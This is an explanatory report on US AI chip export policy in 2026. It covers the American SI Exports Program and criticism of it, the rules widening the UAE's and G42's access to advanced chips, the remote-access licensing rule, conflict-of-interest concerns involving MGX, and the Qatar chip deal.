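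On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order that appears on the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) page. Federal agencies had to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (SI) in their communications, websites, reports and policy documents, while existing laws kept the old term, according to the Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. AI researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, but the government's term also covers ordinary AI products. The American AI Exports Program became the American SI Exports Program, and the office that receives its applications now appears online as the International Trade Administration's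 *National SI Center* (2026).

American commercial diplomats are to offer the 33 packages to foreign governments and companies from what Commerce calls a "menu". The chosen consortia get priority meetings with foreign officials, faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). Some of the financing could come from ExportAI, which the Export-Import Bank launched in May 2026 to finance exports designated by Commerce, according to the law firm Pillsbury. But the call for proposals ruled out any guarantee of a license, a loan or government advocacy in a particular deal.

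Salesforce, an American business software company, leads one of the 33 consortia. Its package runs on the company's own cloud platform and includes data management from Informatica, models from Salesforce and other companies, and software for building AI agents. Salesforce could offer a "full stack" without planning a data center abroad because the hardware layer includes cloud services, and Commerce had promised to interpret the layers "expansively". A designated package can therefore involve no new overseas data center, unlike the Abu Dhabi campus, so the number of packages is a poor guide to how many chips will leave the United States.

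A second phase opened for applications on November 30. Companies can now seek support for a single deal and no longer have to offer every layer.

### Would these deals have happened anyway?

The most detailed criticism of the program came from Winter-Levy and Tawil in Just Security's *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, published before the June 30 deadline. They agreed with the program's aim but thought most of the sales credited to it might be ones American companies would have made anyway. They cited the first project marketed under the program, an AI data center in South Korea. South Korea is a close ally with an advanced technology industry and already buys from American suppliers.

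Winter-Levy and Tawil blamed the problem on how Commerce chooses proposals. The call for proposals named no priority countries, did not define the "national interest" that proposals had to serve, and explained the four selection criteria in fewer than 70 words. Companies therefore chose the markets, and they usually prefer ones where they expect to sell. Winter-Levy and Tawil wanted Commerce to publish a list of large countries that might still choose Chinese technology, then ask each applicant what was blocking its deal and how federal help would remove the obstacle.

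They also thought the US government's involvement could put buyers off. Many governments want American AI without appearing to depend on Washington, and a package with official backing makes that harder. The French government's decision to store health data on Microsoft's cloud caused years of controversy over possible American access, and France eventually moved to a domestic supplier.

No official seems to have replied directly to Winter-Levy and Tawil, but part of an answer was already in the call for proposals. Commerce had written that a proposal would generally have a stronger case if American help could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. This is close to the test they wanted, and they gave the department too little credit for it. But it is only a preference, and Commerce can still designate a package for any foreign market.

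William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, made a broader case for the program in a Commerce Department release, saying it would expand exports, support "high-value U.S. jobs" and help ensure that the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. By that standard, a sale to South Korea is as good as a sale to a contested market, but a sale to either that would have happened without the program does not expand exports.

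The large number of applications does not show whether the program leads to new sales. Applying costs little compared with the value of a possible government loan, so companies have reason to apply even for deals that do not need help. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Its designation may win it customers it could not have reached alone, or it may add an official label to sales it would have made anyway.

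The single-deal phase moves toward what the critics recommended, which was for Commerce to concentrate on specific opportunities unless it gave the standing consortia clearer direction. But they also acknowledged a problem that better criteria cannot solve. The deals that most need government support are often the weakest commercially, and the countries where China is a serious competitor are the most likely to want both American and Chinese suppliers.

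### Two routes for American AI exports

Nothing suggests that the UAE deal went through the export program. The two governments announced it two months before Trump signed the order. In November 2025, more than four months before the program accepted its first proposal, the Commerce Department approved G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. In July 2026, while the 78 applications were under review, BIS made further exports to the UAE easier by changing its regulations, Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*.

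The administration kept making deals with Gulf governments after the export program was running. On November 23, 2026, a week after the first designations, the Commerce Department (2026) announced that it would authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. The national AI company, QAI, can receive up to 100,000, and American companies operating in Qatar can receive up to 200,000. QAI's share is a third of the total, compared with the fifth that G42 was to get under the reported draft of the UAE deal. Commerce likened the security terms to those of "prior deals with other countries in the region" and did not mention the export program. In the call for proposals, the department had reserved the right to support American companies outside the program.

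| | Export program | UAE deal |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process | American companies | the two governments |
| Buyer | none needed for a standing package | G42 and American cloud companies |
| Contents | all five layers for a standing package | chips and data centers, with no published rule on models |
| Finance | possible US loans, guarantees and insurance | Emirati investment in the United States |
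| Permission to export chips | existing rules, with priority review | individual licenses, then a license exemption for named buyers from July 2026 |

The program has little to offer the UAE. G42 no longer needs a license for advanced chips, so faster license reviews don't help it, and Emirati funds are supposed to finance American data centers rather than borrow from Washington. A poorer country without direct access to the White House has more to gain. Three days after the first designations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) began requiring licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. This made faster reviews more valuable in some of the contested markets.

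The UAE also joined Pax Silica in January 2026. This State Department initiative brings partner countries into economic security agreements covering the AI supply chain. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* pairs Pax Silica with the export program as efforts to promote and protect American AI exports. In August 2026 the State Department added a program to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Joining Pax Silica did not exempt the UAE from American chip controls, and G42 continued to need licenses for another six months.

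## How the UAE's access to chips was widened, 2025–2026

When Trump unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025, no American company yet had a license from his administration to send chips there. Talks over security and the UAE's promised investment in the United States delayed the licenses through the summer. BIS approved the first ones in September 2025, for Microsoft but not G42.

### The first licenses

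Microsoft published the quantities in November 2025. Under licenses from the Biden administration, it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE. The September licenses covered the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, which Microsoft would ship as GB300s, a much newer chip. An A100 scores about 5,000 TPP on the BIS scale, so if Microsoft's conversion follows that score, the new licenses covered about 300 million TPP, a little under 40% of the Diffusion Rule's three-year ceiling for the whole country.

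American officials had pushed for this arrangement, in which an American company builds and runs the data centers, according to Middle East Eye. Some did not want Gulf states to have unfettered access to the technology. G42 was still waiting for its own license in early November. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who sits on G42's board, said the approval "should come" but nobody could predict when, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*.

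About two weeks later, on November 19, the Commerce Department authorized up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, hours after Trump hosted the Saudi crown prince at an investment forum, according to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026). G42's allotment was about a third of its annual share under the reported draft. At 2 kilowatts per chip, it would use 70 of the 200 megawatts planned for the first stage of Stargate UAE. By July 2026, G42 had received only the "first batch" that Just Security described.

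### The Iran war and the campus

The United States and Israel began their air campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at the Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iran's attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that presented Stargate UAE as a possible target and mapped its supposed location. Two of Reuters' sources confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked.

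Emirati officials have since reconsidered putting 5 gigawatts in one place. Four people told Reuters that the project would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were also considering air defenses, underground construction and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside the mountains of the north and northeast. The first gigawatt was expected to stay where it was, with more protection. G42 did not really deny the report, saying that work was "progressing as planned" but that the details were under continuous review.

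State-backed companies took steps to protect their staff and kept building the campus during the war, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. In October, Nvidia executive Ruth Berry said the company's plans for the region "have not changed", according to Combs's *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict* (2026).

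Some accounts put the capacity due in 2026 at 500 megawatts, but OpenAI's original announcement and the Reuters report in September both give 200. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first phase was expected to be running by the end of the year. On October 26, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described the first 200 megawatts as "expected". No announcement that they were in operation seems to have appeared by December 5.

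### The rule of July 10, 2026

On July 10, 2026, BIS stopped requiring licenses for the main buyers. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, the rule published in the Federal Register, took effect the same day without a public comment period. It moves the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to the favorable group A:5.

That move would normally have exempted the whole country from the chip controls, because BIS was enforcing the license requirement only for countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5 that were not also in A:5. But BIS made an exception for the UAE and still requires a license for advanced AI chips unless the final recipient (the "ultimate consignee") and every end user are approved entities.

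BIS approved all UAE government agencies, including the defense ministry and the armed forces. It also approved eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. G42 and Core42 are the only Emirati companies approved.

Membership of A:5 also gives access to License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which lets exporters send certain military items, satellites and other sensitive goods without a license. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that BIS limited this exception to approved entities as well. The government agencies and the American companies can use it, so Microsoft could bring in thermal imaging cameras to guard a data center. G42 and Core42 cannot use it because BIS approved them only to receive advanced chips and servers without a license.

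The rule sets no limit on the number of chips. It includes neither the 2025 draft's figure of 500,000 a year nor the draft's division of chips between G42 and American companies. BIS expected to receive only about 50 fewer license applications a year, but one license can cover tens of thousands of chips, as G42's did.

BIS gave mostly military and diplomatic reasons. The United States had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in 2024, and BIS credited it with a "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presented the chip access as a reward, and Freifeld noted the UAE's growing importance in Washington's strategy toward Iran. The UAE's help in the war is good evidence that it is a useful ally, but much weaker evidence that G42 can keep Chinese users off its machines.

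BIS also praised the UAE's own export controls and its investment in the United States, which it valued at over $1 trillion. That figure seems to include money the UAE has pledged but not yet spent. BIS's press release *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) adds that the UAE reaffirmed its promise of matching investment in American AI infrastructure. Neither document states how much the UAE has invested under that promise.

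### Four buyers of the same server

How the rule works is easiest to see by sending the same Nvidia server to four buyers in Abu Dhabi.

| Recipient and user | License needed under the July rule? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's UAE subsidiary | no | Microsoft's approval covers its subsidiaries |
| G42 | no, until April 6, 2027 | BIS approved G42 for a limited time |
| MGX | yes | BIS did not approve MGX but intends to review its applications favorably |
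| An unlisted state-owned company | yes | the approval of government agencies leaves out state-owned companies |

Microsoft would still need a license if it planned to hand the server over to an unlisted Emirati company, because every end user must have approval.

The law firm Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* (2026) warns exporters that the favorable policy does not make MGX, the state-backed investment fund, an approved entity. But the test covers whoever receives and uses the server and does not mention whoever pays for it. On that reading, MGX could buy servers for G42 without a license, as long as G42 received them and was the only user.

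The state-owned company can ask BIS to add it to the list. The commerce secretary must consult the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser and decide within 30 days, so the list could grow quickly.

### G42's deadline

BIS wrote that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, they will have to apply to keep their status. It did not define a US company. In other chip rules, BIS looks at where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. By that test, G42 would have to move its headquarters to the United States or come under an American parent, a large change for a company so closely tied to the Emirati state.

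The binding text is stricter than BIS's explanation of it. The approval "shall automatically expire" on April 6 unless BIS gives notice, with no exception if G42 has become an American company.

This restores some of the leverage that critics thought the administration had surrendered in July. Washington can end G42's exemption by doing nothing. But it can't recall chips G42 receives before the deadline, and G42 has a strong reason to order as many as it can before then.

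### Safeguards and who checks them

The best-documented safeguard predates the Trump administration. In April 2024 Microsoft and G42 signed the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it is a binding contract between the two companies, written in consultation with the US and UAE governments. Microsoft says the agreement commits both companies to meet or exceed American standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and Know Your Customer checks. Another safeguard is the monitoring system that G42 volunteered to build and Helberg praised.

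Almost everything public about these measures comes from the companies or from officials who support the sales. No outside audit of the agreement or of G42's system seems to be available. BIS has its own export control staff in the UAE who can check shipments independently, but it has not published their findings from the data centers.

The July rule also removed one way for BIS to require safeguards. Microsoft said its 2025 licenses came with "updated and stringent technology safeguards", which BIS could demand because Microsoft needed its permission. The rule attaches no comparable conditions to chips that approved entities receive without a license. For new shipments, the safeguards seem to depend on the framework between the two governments and on what the companies have agreed to.

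Critics fear that chips will physically leave the UAE for China. BIS acknowledged part of this risk in the July rule, writing that smuggling networks might try to exploit the country's good standing and its busy ports and airports. It answered that Emirati authorities enforce their own controls and work closely with American staff. As BIS describes them, those controls cover shipments, not chips that a Chinese company rents over a network.

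### The remote access rule of November 2026

For years this kind of rental needed no license. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a GB300 could therefore rent one in another country. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS now makes "contestable assertions" about whether some of those past arrangements were legal.

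The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license when an exporter knows that advanced AI chips are going to a data center that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. That is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s, fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. If a data center takes on such customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator must get the license. Data centers that already served them have 90 days, until February 17, 2027.

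The rule binds approved entities in the UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the new requirement in Part 744 of its regulations, which covers forbidden uses and users, and it had written in July that approval "does not overcome" the requirements in that part. BIS says the new requirement applies to data centers "wherever located". If G42 or Microsoft wanted to rent 1,000 B200s to the Emirati subsidiary of a Chinese company, it would need a license even though it had received the chips without one.

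G42 also could not avoid the threshold by spreading the customer's work across several sites, because BIS adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources and work as a single system. This rule could matter if the Abu Dhabi campus becomes a network.

The rule still lets Chinese customers rent computing power below the threshold, and online retailers and social media companies can exceed it for their recommendation systems. It also relies on data centers to find out who really owns their customers. BIS has threatened to penalize countries that tolerate evasion, including by lowering their status in the export control system, so the UAE could lose the status it gained in July.

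The UAE is not among the five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, that BIS singled out for a high risk of diversion. American companies in those five countries can avoid the license requirement if monthly reports are filed, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The July rule has no such reporting condition for American companies in the UAE.

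The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, a very unusual arrangement. The stated aim was to treat remote access more like physical shipments.

Congress may go further on chip controls. Nvidia's Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026 after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. Hancock reports that Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer then urged Congress to pass several chip-control bills, and that Moolenaar called for controls in the annual defense bill. Soliman told Hancock that the G42 and Humain deals rest on agreements between governments and should survive Huang's departure.

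### MGX and the Trump family's crypto company

BIS gave no reason for its favorable policy toward MGX. The fund had already done business with the president's family. In May 2025, two weeks before Trump arrived in Abu Dhabi, World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family co-founded, announced that MGX would use the company's stablecoin, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance. A stablecoin's issuer promises to redeem each digital token for a dollar, invests the dollars it receives, and keeps the interest. At 4% interest, $2 billion held in USD1 would earn the issuer about $80 million a year.

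In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that four days before Trump's inauguration, a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs both MGX and G42, had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. Critics called this a conflict of interest, since Trump's administration later decided whether Sheikh Tahnoon's companies could have American chips. The White House denied any conflict and said Trump's assets were in a trust that his children manage. World Liberty denied that the investment had anything to do with chips.

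No public evidence shows that the money bought the licenses. G42 waited ten months after the reported purchase for its first approval, and Microsoft got one before G42 did. But even without proof of a trade, there was a conflict of interest, because officials who answer to the president were making decisions worth billions of dollars to a man who had invested in the president's family business. In MGX's case, they did not explain their decision.

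### The Qatar deal

The agreement with Qatar on November 23, 2026 is more specific than anything Washington has published about the UAE.

| | UAE | Qatar |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | no published limit; 500,000 a year in the 2025 draft | up to 300,000 through 2028 |
| Share for American companies | four-fifths in the draft; none fixed in the July rule | two-thirds |
| National company | G42, without a license until April 2027 | QAI, up to 100,000 chips |
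| Investment in the United States | includes matching AI data centers | part of a wider economic partnership |

The Commerce Department said the Qatar deal has rules on physical access, remote access and Know Your Customer checks, and that BIS will monitor compliance "on an ongoing basis". The department has not published the detailed terms. It has agreed to authorize the exports but has not announced a license exemption like the UAE's, so it may be able to withhold later shipments if Qatar breaks the terms.

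Qatar's limit is also much lower. Spread over the deal's roughly two years, 300,000 chips is less than a third of the annual rate in the UAE draft. In June 2025, Moolenaar had asked for numerical limits on the UAE's computing power. Qatar got numerical limits instead, but they count chips.
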